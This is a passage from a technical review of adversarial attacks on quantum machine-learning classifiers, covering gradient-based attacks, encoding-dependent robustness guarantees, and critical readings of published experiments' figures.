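Both procedures need a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. A common choice is the cross-entropy, L = −ln P, where P is the probability that the measurement gives the correct label. It is zero when the classifier is certain and right, and grows without limit as P approaches zero. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases.

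For an input of x = 0.75, the one-qubit classifier with output y = cos 2x gives the correct label a probability of 0.535, so the loss is 0.62. The slope of the loss there is 2 tan x, or 1.86. Because the slope is positive, the attacker increases x. The step to 0.80, which flipped the label in the earlier example, raises the loss to 0.72.

In a simulation, software finds the gradient by automatic differentiation, which records every operation in the calculation and works backwards through them with the chain rule. This doesn't work on a quantum processor, because nobody can read the intermediate states. There the attacker can use the parameter-shift rule. If an input number xᵢ enters the circuit as the angle of a standard single-qubit rotation, then

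∂y/∂xᵢ = ½ [ y(xᵢ + π/2) − y(xᵢ − π/2) ],

with all the other numbers unchanged. The shifts are large, yet the result is exact. The output varies with any one such angle as a sine wave around some constant, and two points half a period apart are enough to calculate the slope of a sine wave midway between them.

*When cheap gradients fail* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form that covers the one-qubit example, where the rotation angle is 2x. The shifts in x are π/4, and the factor of ½ disappears. Running the circuit at x = 1.535 gives y = −0.9975, and running it at x = −0.035 gives y = 0.9975. Subtracting the second result from the first gives −1.995, the slope of cos 2x at x = 0.75. The attacker needs two such circuits for every input number, each repeated for many shots, unless the classifier is small enough to simulate.

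The first broad study of these attacks is *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* by Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), which has the same main title as the later survey by Razavi-Far and colleagues. It prints the parameter-shift rule with the loss in place of y. That version is not exact for the cross-entropy, because a logarithm of a sine wave is no longer a sine wave. In the one-qubit example it gives a slope of 6.7 when the true value is 1.86. The correct procedure is to apply the rule to the probability P and divide the result by −P. The slip doesn't affect the attacks in the paper, which all ran in simulation with automatic differentiation. (Razavi-Far and colleagues describe them as using the parameter-shift rule.)

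The rule also works for quantum kernel methods, in which a quantum computer measures the overlap between pairs of encoded inputs and a classical algorithm classifies the inputs. *Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* (2026), another survey, describes an attack that differentiates these overlaps and changes medical images step by step in the direction that raises the loss. All 50 altered images fooled the classifier.

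### One step or several

For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the change in the corresponding number. If the budget allows every number to change by at most ε, that sum is largest when each number moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, c*)),

where c* is the correct class. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best direction is the gradient itself.

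The gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss. The basic iterative method, or BIM, takes several short steps of size α and recalculates the gradient before each one:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, c*)).

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a correction after every step:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, c*)) ].

The projection Π returns the input to the nearest point within the budget. If each number may change by at most ε, Π moves any number that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. This correction lets the attacker take larger steps and explore more of the permitted region, often from several random starting points. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces c* with the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that label.

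With amplitude encoding, the squared amplitudes also have to add up to 1, so Lu, Duan and Deng rescale the state after each step. Their projection only does this rescaling and doesn't enforce a perturbation budget, so the size and number of the steps determine how far the input moves.

### Changing amplitudes or rotating qubits

In an additive attack, the attacker changes each component of the input vector independently, which means changing 256 numbers for a 16 × 16 image. This is easy while the image is still classical data, because the attacker can edit the pixels directly. But if the attacker must alter an existing quantum state, the same change requires a precise operation on all the qubits at once, which is hard to do in a laboratory.

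Lu, Duan and Deng therefore also tested what they call functional attacks, which rotate each qubit separately. The attacker places one layer of single-qubit gates U(ω) in front of the classifier and calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the gates' angles ω. For FGSM this gives

ω = ε · sign(∇L(U(ω)|ψ⟩, c*)),

with the gradient taken at ω = 0, where the layer does nothing. A general rotation has three angles, so an eight-qubit image gives the attacker 24 numbers to adjust instead of 256. These gates are much easier to build, but they cannot change the entanglement between qubits, and the resulting state usually does not correspond to any image.

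### The first broad demonstration

Lu, Duan and Deng trained their main classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 9s. They used the same image size and eight-qubit encoding as Gong and Deng, and added one qubit for the answer. After training on 11,633 images, a ten-layer circuit labelled 98% of 2,144 test images correctly.

Five BIM iterations reduced the accuracy of a 20-layer version to zero, while the average fidelity between original and altered states stayed above 0.73. The table shows attacks on other trained circuits and the trace distance corresponding to each average fidelity.

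| Task | Attack | Average fidelity | Trace distance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 9 | BIM, three steps | 0.923 | 0.28 | 15.6% |
| Digits 1 and 9 | FGSM | 0.901 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | BIM, three steps | 0.943 | 0.24 | 23.7% |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | FGSM | 0.528 | 0.69 | 0% |
| Topological phases | BIM, three steps | 0.988 | 0.11 | 31.6% |
| Topological phases | FGSM | 0.952 | 0.22 | 6.3% |

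The fidelities are a better guide to the size of these attacks than the step sizes in the paper. The step size listed for the first row is 0.1. Changing each of the 256 amplitudes by 0.1 would produce a change of length 1.6, which is longer than the state itself and hard to reconcile with a fidelity of 0.92 after three steps.

Lu, Duan and Deng consider 0.73 a fairly high fidelity because the state space has so many dimensions. A better comparison is with the margin. For a two-class classifier with output y, any state that gets the other label has a fidelity with the original of at most

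F = ½ (1 + √(1 − y²)).

The limit on fidelity does not depend on the number of qubits. If the classifier gives the correct label with probability 0.78, then y is 0.56 and flipping the label lowers the fidelity to 0.91 or less. If the probability is 1, the limit is 0.5. At a fidelity of 0.73, an attack could in principle flip a label that had a probability of 0.94. The attacks at 0.90 and above are therefore more impressive than the one at 0.73, although they imply that the classifier was not very confident to begin with.

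In the paper's sample images, the altered digits look almost the same as the originals to a person, but a small visual change is not necessarily a small change in the quantum state. The average fidelity between the altered and original digits is 0.916, which would barely allow the label to flip, since the classifier labelled the originals correctly with more than 78% confidence. Yet the paper also reports 73% confidence in the wrong label after the attack. If confidence means the measured probability, the correct label's probability fell from more than 0.78 to 0.27. That drop requires a trace distance of at least 0.51, but a fidelity of 0.916 allows only 0.29. Either the confidences were rescaled or the numbers describe different images.

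An attacker who can only rotate the qubits separately fools the classifier less often, despite damaging the state far more. After six BIM iterations, the classifier still labelled about 14% of the digits correctly, and the average fidelity had dropped to 0.2.

### Targeted attacks

To test targeted attacks, Lu, Duan and Deng trained a classifier on images of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. It reached 91.6% accuracy. In one example, the classifier gave an image of a 1 the correct label with a probability of about 0.41. After about six iterations of an attack aimed at the label 3, it gave 3 a higher probability than 1.

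They then took each label in turn as the target and attacked all the test images of the other three digits. Three BIM iterations left between 0% and 6.6% of the images correctly labelled, depending on the target, at fidelities of about 0.94. FGSM left 2.1% to 15.7% correctly labelled, at fidelities of about 0.90. Both methods attacked the same circuit here, and for three of the four targets BIM caused more misclassifications with a smaller change to the input.

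Lu, Duan and Deng conclude that an attacker can make the classifier identify any image as a chosen digit, but the accuracy of zero they report means only that every image was misclassified. Some images may have received a label other than the one the attacker chose.

### Attacks on data from physics

The topological-phase classifier in the table classifies images of cold atoms. Physicists release the atoms from a trap and photograph them as they spread, which reveals the atoms' momenta and, indirectly, which phase the material was in. Lu, Duan and Deng simulated such images for a 10 × 10 lattice and trained a ten-layer classifier to separate a topological phase from an ordinary one with around 90% accuracy.

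The classifier's accuracy on these images was below 40% after about six BIM iterations, even though small local disturbances to a material do not change its topological phase. The attacker changes the image rather than the material, and the classifier may rely on features of the image that have little to do with topology. Its margins also seem to have been narrow. At a fidelity of 0.988, an attack can only flip labels whose probability was below about 61%, yet three iterations at that average fidelity fooled the classifier on most of the images.

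The third task used quantum data, namely ground states of the Ising model, a chain of eight quantum magnets in a field. The magnets align with one another when the field is weak and with the field when it is strong. The classifier told these two phases apart with about 98% accuracy. Ten BIM iterations reduced the accuracy to zero, and the misclassified states included some far from the transition between the phases. These attacks were additive, so carrying them out on real magnets would require the kind of precise operation on all qubits that the functional attacks were meant to avoid.

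Lu, Duan and Deng also tried adversarial examples computed on classical networks, but these were less effective. They tested adversarial training as well, and it helped against the attack used in training.

### Random changes of the same size

To test whether attacks do more damage than random noise, Lu, Duan and Deng applied depolarising noise to the input qubits of their 20-layer digit classifiers. Each qubit had some probability of undergoing one of three random errors, and they averaged the results over 1,000 random runs. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the noise increased and the average fidelity dropped, whereas under attack it fell steeply as soon as the fidelity began to drop.

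The contrast is real, but the comparison is imperfect. If each run draws its errors at random, as the averaging suggests, then at low noise most runs contain no error. When an error occurs, it swaps amplitudes or reverses their signs across the whole image. An average fidelity of 0.9 could then mean that nine images in ten are untouched and the tenth is scrambled, whereas the attacker changes every image a little. One would expect a growing share of scrambled images to produce a straight-line decline.

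Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026), in *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, made a cleaner comparison between FGSM and uniform random noise. Their four-qubit classifier labels network traffic as harmless or as part of an attack that floods a server with requests. It receives four numbers, each as the angle of one qubit. The researchers changed these angles with each method, under the same limit on the size of the changes, for two trained models with similar accuracy but very different margins.

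| Model | Budget ε | Flipped by FGSM | Flipped by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin (median 0.07) | 0.05 | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| Narrow margin (median 0.07) | 0.50 | 91.1% | 26.7% |
| Wide margin (median 0.54) | 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Wide margin (median 0.54) | 0.50 | 71.7% | 3.5% |

The percentages are shares of the hostile traffic that the model had classified correctly before the change. The random noise was smaller on average, because FGSM always uses the whole budget and uniform noise rarely does. The difference in size cannot explain the gap, because on the narrow-margin model, random noise with ten times the budget still flipped fewer labels than FGSM did.

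The margins matter as much as the gradient. A change of 1.6% of the input range made the narrow-margin model lose half its detections, while the wide-margin model lost none. There was little sign of this difference in their accuracy on clean traffic, which was 86.8% for the narrow-margin model and 92.2% for the wide-margin one. Ajmal and colleagues trained the two models with different optimisers, so they claim only that the margin is associated with vulnerability, not that it causes it. The trace-distance limit makes a causal link plausible, because an attacker must move the state further to overcome a wider margin.

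### A failed attack on rotation angles

Catak, Seo and Cali (2025), in *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, concluded that quantum classifiers are vulnerable to changes in their classical input but barely vulnerable to changes in the quantum state. This conclusion would be important if it held. They trained a two-qubit classifier with four adjustable angles on the "two moons" dataset, a standard test in which points on a plane form two interlocking crescents. The classifier labelled 88% of 100 test points correctly.

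FGSM and PGD reduced the accuracy to about 71% with a budget of 0.5, or half the standard deviation of each coordinate. A third attack, which Catak and colleagues call quantum-state perturbation, had almost no effect, and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points when averaged over all budgets. They infer that the weakness comes mainly from the classical representation of the data and suggest looking for encodings that exploit this difference in vulnerability.

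Their quantum-state attack, however, added uniform random noise to the rotation angles that encode the input. In this circuit the rotation angles come directly from the two coordinates, so the "classical" and "quantum" attacks changed essentially the same two quantities, but only the classical attack used the gradient. The result matches what Ajmal and colleagues found when they compared guided and random changes. Both groups interpret their results as a measure of how much the gradient helps an attacker.

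The state could not be harder to attack than the data, because an attacker who can alter the state can also prepare every state that an altered input would produce. A competent attack on the state would therefore do at least as well as FGSM on the data. The experiment shows that its third attack was weak and gives no evidence that the state is robust.

The PGD test was not very demanding either. It used ten steps of ε/10, so the input could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction, and the projection never changed anything. If the signs of the gradient stay the same along the path, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. This probably explains why both methods lowered accuracy by the same average amount, 6.9 percentage points. Larger steps and several random starts would have made the test harder.

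### Attacks designed for quantum states

Several newer methods measure the size of the allowed perturbation in the space of quantum states. *On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) proposes a version of FGSM that perturbs the encoded state directly, and Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a family of related attacks.

Their state-space FGSM applies a small rotation to the density matrix,

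ρ′ = e^(−iεsH) ρ e^(iεsH),

where the matrix H fixes the axis of the rotation and s is +1 or −1, whichever raises the loss. A rotation always produces a valid quantum state, so the attacker doesn't need to rescale anything. But everything depends on the choice of H, since a rotation about a poorly chosen axis may leave the output almost unchanged.

Trace-distance PGD takes repeated gradient steps on ρ and projects the result back to the states within a trace distance ε of the original. The projection must also restore a valid density matrix, because a gradient step can produce negative probabilities. The survey's formula for the step has a minus sign, which suits a targeted attack, but an untargeted attack on the correct label needs a plus sign. Other distances could also bound the perturbation. Liao and colleagues show that the Bures and Hellinger distances also limit how much a classifier's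 confidence can change.

A third method adapts an attack by Carlini and Wagner on classical networks. Instead of fixing a budget, it looks for the smallest change that works, by minimising

c · ℓ(ρ′) + T(ρ, ρ′),

where T is the trace distance, ℓ is a loss that is low when the attack succeeds and c sets the balance between the two. The attacker repeats the search for different values of c, typically between 0.001 and 1,000. According to Razavi-Far and colleagues, this finds smaller perturbations than PGD but takes many more steps.

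If the classifier is small, an attacker who can change the quantum state directly can do better than any of these methods. When the data enter only at the start of the circuit, the output is y = Tr(Mρ), where M is a fixed matrix that describes the trained circuit and its measurement, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The output is linear in the state ρ. The states within a given trace distance of the original form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted states is also permitted. Maximising a linear function over this set is a semidefinite programme, which standard algorithms solve without getting stuck in a local optimum. The attacker can therefore compute the strongest possible attack, which is rarely feasible for a deep classical network. For n qubits the matrices have 2ⁿ rows, so a classical computer can do this only for a modest number of qubits. The method also doesn't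 help an attacker who can change only the data, because y is not linear in pixel values or rotation angles.

Unlike these methods, which all require knowledge of the circuit, the quantum boundary attack needs only the predicted labels. The attacker starts with a large random change that causes a wrong label, then repeatedly tries random adjustments and keeps those that shrink the change while the label stays wrong. Razavi-Far and colleagues state that the number of queries grows as the square root of the dimension, which would be about 32 for ten qubits. That seems optimistic for a random search, since in 1,024 dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any useful one.

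Another attack, QFGSM, changes the circuit's trained angles instead of the input. *Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* reports that QFGSM lowered a malware classifier's accuracy much more than random changes to the same angles did. The attack uses the same mathematics as FGSM, but it requires write access to the model, and an attacker with that access could also replace the model.

Most of this work uses circuits small enough that attacks are easy to compute. In the overview by Razavi-Far and colleagues, seven of the eight studies of evasion attacks assume white-box access, and none uses more than twelve qubits. An ordinary laptop can simulate a circuit of that size, so an attacker who knows its angles can compute the gradient by automatic differentiation, without a quantum computer.

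## How data encoding limits what an attacker can do

An attacker who can edit only the classical data can reach only the states that the encoding produces. How far those states are from the original depends on the designer's choice of encoding, so the exponential vulnerability of Haar-random states doesn't show how much damage this attacker can do. In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) look for guarantees against three such attacks: small changes spread over the whole input, large changes to a few numbers, and a single change meant to fool the classifier on every input.

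### The margin as a guarantee

In the formula y = Tr(Mρ) for a two-class classifier's output, the matrix M = U†ZU combines the trained circuit U with the final measurement Z, and its eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Dowling and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that every state within a 1-norm distance |y| of the input's state gets the same label as the input. The proof takes two lines:

|y(ρ) − y(σ)| = |Tr(M(ρ − σ))| ≤ ‖ρ − σ‖₁,

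so if ‖ρ − σ‖₁ < |y(ρ)|, then y(σ) has the same sign as y(ρ).

The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of M exceeds 1 in absolute value. Because the 1-norm distance is twice the trace distance, the inequality means that an attacker must move the state by a trace distance of at least half the margin. The theorem also covers noisy circuits, since noise can only bring two states closer. In that case y is the noisy output, which is usually smaller.

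### From pixels to states

Using the theorem requires knowing how far a change in the pixels moves the state. If the attacker can change each of N pixels by at most ε, the whole change δ has a Euclidean length of at most √N ε.

With amplitude encoding, the state is the image vector x scaled to length 1. A change of length ‖δ‖ can turn x by at most an angle whose sine is ‖δ‖/‖x‖, and the 1-norm distance between two pure states with real amplitudes is twice the sine of the angle between them. If r is the root-mean-square pixel value, then ‖x‖ = √N r, and

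‖ρ − σ‖₁ ≤ 2√N ε / ‖x‖ = 2ε / r.

A larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, but its vector is also longer, so a change of the same size turns it by a smaller angle. These effects cancel out, so the number of pixels does not affect how far the attacker can turn the vector.

With angle encoding, each pixel rotates its own qubit. Changing one pixel by ε lowers the fidelity of its qubit to cos² ε, and the fidelities of the N qubits multiply, so

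‖ρ − σ‖₁ = 2√(1 − cos²ᴺ ε) ≈ 2√N ε

for small changes. Here a larger image does help the attacker. Dense encoding, which loads two numbers into each qubit, has the same dependence on N.

Dowling and colleagues give these results as scaling laws, ε for amplitude encoding and √N ε for the other two. They leave out the constants, and one formula in their appendix has a factor of ½ where ¼ is correct. Neither affects the scaling, but the constants decide whether the theorem protects a given image. The pixels of an MNIST digit run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square value of about 0.33, which gives these limits for its 784 pixels:

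| Encoding | Qubits | Largest 1-norm change, ε = 0.01 | Largest 1-norm change, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | 10 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Dense | 392 | 0.4 to 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Angle | 784 | 0.55 | 2.0 |

The 1-norm distance between two states is at most 2, and the margin is at most 1. At ε = 0.1, the theorem therefore does not protect any angle-encoded digit. Under amplitude encoding, it protects digits with a margin above 0.6, which means the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.8. The exact limit for pure states is slightly better, a margin of 0.58. At ε = 0.3, which classical researchers often allow on MNIST, the possible change under amplitude encoding is 1.8, so the theorem does not protect any digit.

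Digits are a hard case because most of their pixels are black, which makes r small. Colour photographs from CIFAR-10 have a root-mean-square value of about 0.54. At the usual budget of 8/255, an amplitude-encoded photograph moves by at most 0.12, so a margin of 0.12 is enough. This advantage shrinks when designers first subtract the average pixel value from every image, as many do, because that reduces r to about 0.25 and roughly doubles the margin required.

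A designer who uses angle encoding could divide all the angles by ten, so that the same change in pixels moves the state only a tenth as far. But the states for images of different classes would also be closer together, making them harder for the classifier to separate.

### A quantum classifier as a quadratic form

For real data, an amplitude-encoded classifier has a simple classical description. The state is x/‖x‖, so the output is xᵀMx/‖x‖². The matrix M may contain complex numbers, but its imaginary part is antisymmetric, meaning that the entry for pixels i and j is minus the entry for j and i. The two cancel in the sum. If A is the real part of M, this leaves

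y = xᵀAx / ‖x‖².

The matrix A is symmetric, and its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1 because it is the average of M and its complex conjugate, both of which have eigenvalues of +1 and −1. The classifier multiplies every pair of pixel values, gives each product a fixed weight, adds the weighted products and divides by the squared length of the image. Adding layers can change the weights but cannot make this formula more complicated.

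With two pixels, A could be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1. Then y = (x₁² − x₂²)/(x₁² + x₂²), and the label depends on which pixel is brighter. The input (3, 4) has y = −0.28. The attacker can bring it to the boundary by changing each pixel by 0.5, to (3.5, 3.5). This moves the state by 0.283 in 1-norm, just above the 0.28 that Theorem 1 requires. The input (6, 8) has the same state and the same margin, but the attacker has to change each pixel by 1.

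The attacker can also use the formula to compute the gradient, 2(Ax − yx)/‖x‖², without a quantum computer. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, the attacker can find the smallest change that reaches y = 0, because standard methods can exactly minimise a length under a single quadratic constraint. For MNIST, the matrix has about 615,000 entries, which a laptop can handle easily.

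For amplitude encoding and real data, a classical program that computes the same quadratic form as the quantum classifier in Theorem 1 has the same margin and the same guarantee. Dowling and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem in this case when they attribute their guarantees to genuinely quantum properties and call them unavailable to classical machine learning. The protection comes from the limit on the eigenvalues of A together with the division by ‖x‖². A quantum circuit imposes the eigenvalue limit automatically, whereas a classical designer has to choose it, and designers of most deep classical networks do not.

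### How large the margins are

Theorem 1 is useful only if trained classifiers have large margins on new inputs. For a typical Haar-random state of ten qubits, the margin is about 0.03. With amplitude encoding, a change of 0.005 per pixel, little more than one of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image, could then be enough to flip the label.

Dowling and colleagues argue that real inputs are different because training pushes their margins up. Their example of a loss is −y multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1. Minimising it maximises the average signed margin, which counts correct outputs as positive and wrong ones as negative. They combine this with a known result on how well quantum classifiers generalise. With high probability, the average loss on new inputs from the same source differs from the average loss on the training set S by at most order

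√(T log T / |S|),

where T is the number of trainable gates and |S| the number of training examples. The formula doesn't contain the number of qubits. If training achieves a large average margin and the training set is large enough, new inputs will also have a large average margin, whatever the size of the state space. The assumption applies only to the original inputs, so it doesn't matter that the altered ones come from an attacker.

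The argument counters the claim that margins must shrink exponentially, but it leaves questions open. With 300 trainable gates and the 11,633 images on which Lu, Duan and Deng trained their digit classifier, the square root is about 0.38 before an unspecified constant factor, which is a large uncertainty for a margin that can be at most 1. Circuits with more qubits usually have more gates, so the uncertainty can still depend on the number of qubits through T. The average margin is also a poor guide to individual inputs. If half of them had a margin of 1 and the other half a margin near 0, the average would be about 0.5, but an attacker could easily flip half the labels.

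The data also limit the margins. Theorem 1's inequality implies that the outputs for two images can differ by at most the 1-norm distance between their states. If an image of a 4 and an image of a 9 have amplitude vectors with an inner product of 0.8, their states are 1.2 apart, so at least one image has a margin of 0.6 or less. Training therefore cannot raise both margins above the threshold for ε = 0.1. Handwritten digits from different classes can easily overlap this much.

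### Changing a few pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels but change them a lot. Theorem 1 still applies to these attacks under amplitude encoding, because only the length of the change matters. Turning one black pixel of a typical digit white moves the state by at most 0.22 in 1-norm, and turning ten white moves it by at most 0.68. So a margin above 0.22 protects a digit from any attack on a single pixel, but not necessarily from attacks on many.

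With angle encoding, changing one pixel can turn its qubit into a state perfectly distinguishable from the original, so Theorem 1 gives no protection. But the change starts on one qubit and affects the classifier's output only if the circuit carries it to the measured qubit. Physicists call a circuit scrambling if it spreads information from one qubit over many. Dowling and colleagues show that a local attack can succeed only if the circuit scrambles.

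A short derivation shows why. Let W be the attacker's rotation of the few qubits involved. If W and M commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, the attack leaves y unchanged. The out-of-time-order correlator, or OTOC, measures how far they are from commuting. In one common convention it is

C = 1 − Re⟨ψ|W†MWM|ψ⟩,

which is 0 if W and M commute and at most 2. (Some authors use the name for the second term alone, which falls as C rises.) The attack changes y by at most √(2C), so it cannot flip the label unless C is at least y²/2. To flip an input with a margin of 0.6, the attacker needs a C of at least 0.18.

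This inequality holds for any input, provided C is evaluated for that input's state. Physicists more often average the correlator over all states, because the average describes the circuit alone. A small average guarantees that the attack barely affects most Haar-random inputs, but this guarantee does not extend to digits, which occupy a tiny and unusual part of the space.

A classifier without scrambling also ignores most of its input. If each layer lets a qubit influence only its two neighbours, a five-layer circuit connects the measured qubit to at most ten others. With one pixel per qubit, the classifier would read at most 11 of a digit's 784 pixels, and changes to the rest would not affect its output. To recognise the digit, it has to gather information from all over the image, which makes local attacks possible. Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found scrambling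 in circuits used for quantum machine learning, which suggests that such circuits may be vulnerable.

### One perturbation for every input

A universal perturbation adds the same numbers to every input. With angle encoding, adding w to a pixel rotates its qubit by a further w, whatever the pixel's original value, so the attack is the same set of single-qubit rotations for every image. With amplitude encoding, adding a fixed pattern and rescaling the vector affects each state differently. Dowling and colleagues make no claim about universal attacks in that case.

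The simplest universal attack would turn M into −M, reversing every output. Whether single-qubit rotations can do this depends on the structure of M. M is a weighted sum of Pauli strings, which are products of one matrix per qubit, chosen from the identity, X, Y and Z. For ten qubits, there are about a million possible strings. The attack is easy if M consists of a single string, but if M is a complicated mixture, the attacker has to reverse a huge number of weights with only one adjustable angle per qubit.

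Local-operator entanglement measures this complexity. To compute it, one treats the list of weights as a quantum state and measures how entangled one group of qubits is with the rest. This entanglement is zero for a single string, but in a chaotic circuit it grows in proportion to depth until it reaches a limit set by the number of qubits. Chaos in this sense is a stronger property than scrambling.

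Clifford circuits show the difference between the two. They use only a restricted set of gates, such as the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1. They can scramble information and entangle every qubit, but they always turn one Pauli string into another single string. An attacker can therefore reverse the output for every input by applying one suitable Pauli gate to a qubit on which the resulting string isn't the identity.

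Take three angle-encoded qubits, with a CNOT from the first to the third and another from the second to the third, and measure the third. The output is

y = cos 2x₁ · cos 2x₂ · cos 2x₃.

Adding π/2 to any one of the three numbers changes the sign of its cosine and so reverses every label. The attack is universal, but the change is large because π/2 is the entire range of the data. An attacker who has to submit valid images can add that much only to a black pixel.

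Dowling and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently chaotic classifiers resist universal attacks. They have a proof for attacks that turn M into −M, which is a stronger condition than changing every label, and numerical evidence for the general case. A general attack only has to change the sign of y for inputs that the classifier will receive. In the abstract of the first preprint, they wrote that they had proved the protection. In the journal version, *Adversarial robustness guarantees for quantum classifiers* (Dowling, West and colleagues, 2026), they write that they show evidence for it, and they call the guarantee a conjecture in a note to their summary table.

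They also simulated a realistic trained classifier, and its behaviour supported both the theorems and the conjecture. But simulations can test the conjecture only for small circuits, because high local-operator entanglement is one thing that makes a quantum circuit hard to simulate.

High entanglement between two halves of the qubits does not by itself guarantee robustness. Suppose a chaotic circuit acts on every qubit except the first, followed by a CNOT from the first qubit to the measured one. The output is then cos 2x₁ times the output of the chaotic circuit, so adding π/2 to x₁ again reverses every label. A random circuit would almost never have this structure, but a designer or a symmetry in the data might introduce it.

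The two kinds of protection also pull in opposite directions. Resistance to local attacks requires a circuit that scrambles little, and resistance to universal attacks requires one that is chaotic, so a designer cannot have both from the same circuit. The results for the three kinds of attack compare as follows:

| Attack | Encoding | What protects the classifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to many pixels | Any, but best for amplitude | A margin larger than the change in the state | Proved for every input |
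| Large change to a few pixels | Amplitude | The same | Proved for every input |
| Large change to a few pixels | Angle or dense | Little scrambling | Proved, but an OTOC averaged over all states covers only random inputs |
| One change for all inputs | Angle or dense | Chaos | Proved under a stronger condition, otherwise a conjecture |

### An experiment that seems to disagree

*SoK* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports that amplitude-encoded classifiers had the best clean accuracy but collapsed under attack, while shallow angle-encoded ones were more stable. This is nearly the reverse of what the theory implies, which is that amplitude encoding should protect better against small changes to many pixels. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security paper that organises a field and often tests its results.)

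Their classifiers had nine qubits and 2 to 50 layers. The researchers trained them on all ten MNIST digits and on AZ-Class, a collection of Android malware from 23 families. Nine qubits cannot hold a whole digit image under either encoding, so they first compressed the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the original numbers with a smaller set that captures most of the variation. The angle-encoded models received nine numbers and the amplitude-encoded models 512. After the circuit, a classical layer turned the nine measured expectation values into a score for each class. The researchers attacked the models with FGSM and PGD in noiseless simulation, with full knowledge of the model.

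The table gives the accuracy under PGD, in per cent, with an ordinary classical network for comparison.

| Data | Model | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Angle, 2 layers | 66.0 | 31.9 | 2.7 |
| MNIST | Angle, 50 layers | 76.9 | 25.4 | 2.6 |
| MNIST | Amplitude, 2 layers | 50.7 | 13.9 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | Amplitude, 50 layers | 92.6 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| MNIST | Classical network | 96.3 | 94.1 | 9.0 |
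| Malware | Angle, 2 layers | 49.8 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Malware | Angle, 50 layers | 32.4 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Malware | Amplitude, 2 layers | 40.1 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Malware | Amplitude, 50 layers | 67.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Malware | Classical network | 95.9 | 92.9 | 9.9 |

Nowmi and colleagues compare models by relative accuracy, the accuracy under attack divided by the clean accuracy, which makes the difference between the encodings look larger than it is. On MNIST at ε = 0.01, the two-layer angle model kept 48% of its clean accuracy and the 50-layer amplitude model kept 24%, but the shares of digits they labelled correctly were closer, at 31.9% and 21.9%. At ε = 0.10, every quantum model's accuracy on MNIST was close to zero, and under FGSM the two-layer amplitude model did slightly better than the two-layer angle model, at 5.0% and 3.3%.

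The malware data provide the clearest case for shallow angle encoding. The two-layer model lost more than half its accuracy at ε = 0.01 but very little more as the attack budget grew tenfold, and it still labelled 15.4% of samples correctly at ε = 0.10. Some samples were evidently close to a decision boundary and others far from any, unless the attack failed on the second group because its gradients were misleading.

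### Margins, scaling and budgets

Theorem 1 gives a minimum distance to the boundary, but that distance may be tiny, so the theorem does not predict that an amplitude-encoded classifier will be robust. Clean accuracy shows only which side of the boundary an input is on. In the SoK's models, the classical layer makes small margins especially likely. Suppose the correct class scores g higher than a rival, and S is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' weights. If the state moves by t in 1-norm, each expectation value changes by at most t, and the score difference changes by at most St. The label is therefore safe from that rival if g/S exceeds t.

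So a classifier can be very confident and still have a small margin. The classical layer can multiply tiny differences between expectation values by large weights, which produces a large g without increasing g/S. Training rewards a large g, so large weights reduce the incentive to separate the expectation values themselves. Nowmi and colleagues use weight decay, which discourages large weights, but they don't report the margins.

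The scaling of the data determines how small the margins must have been, but Nowmi and colleagues do not state how they scaled the compressed data, or whether ε limits the change before or after compression. The choice greatly affects how far an amplitude-encoded digit can move. These estimates assume that PCA subtracts the average image, as it normally does, which leaves a typical digit with a length of about 7.3.

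| What ε limits | Largest 1-norm change, ε = 0.01 | Largest 1-norm change, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values before compression | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| The 512 compressed numbers, unscaled | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| The 512 numbers, each scaled to unit variance | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| The 512 numbers, after scaling the vector to length 1 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

If the attack acted on vectors of length 1, the collapse would be expected. Each compressed number would typically be about 0.04 in size, so a budget of 0.10 would let the attacker change most of them by more than their own value. In the other three cases, the 50-layer amplitude model must have had very small margins. PGD at ε = 0.01 flipped 76% of the digits it had labelled correctly, and for each of those g/S was at most 0.08, 0.06 or 0.02, depending on the case. The expectation value of one qubit in a Haar-random state of nine qubits is typically about 0.04,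 for comparison. All four cases are consistent with Theorem 1. If small margins were the cause, the designer would need to train for larger ones. If the attack acted on vectors of length 1, the researchers would need to choose a budget that suits the scale of the data.

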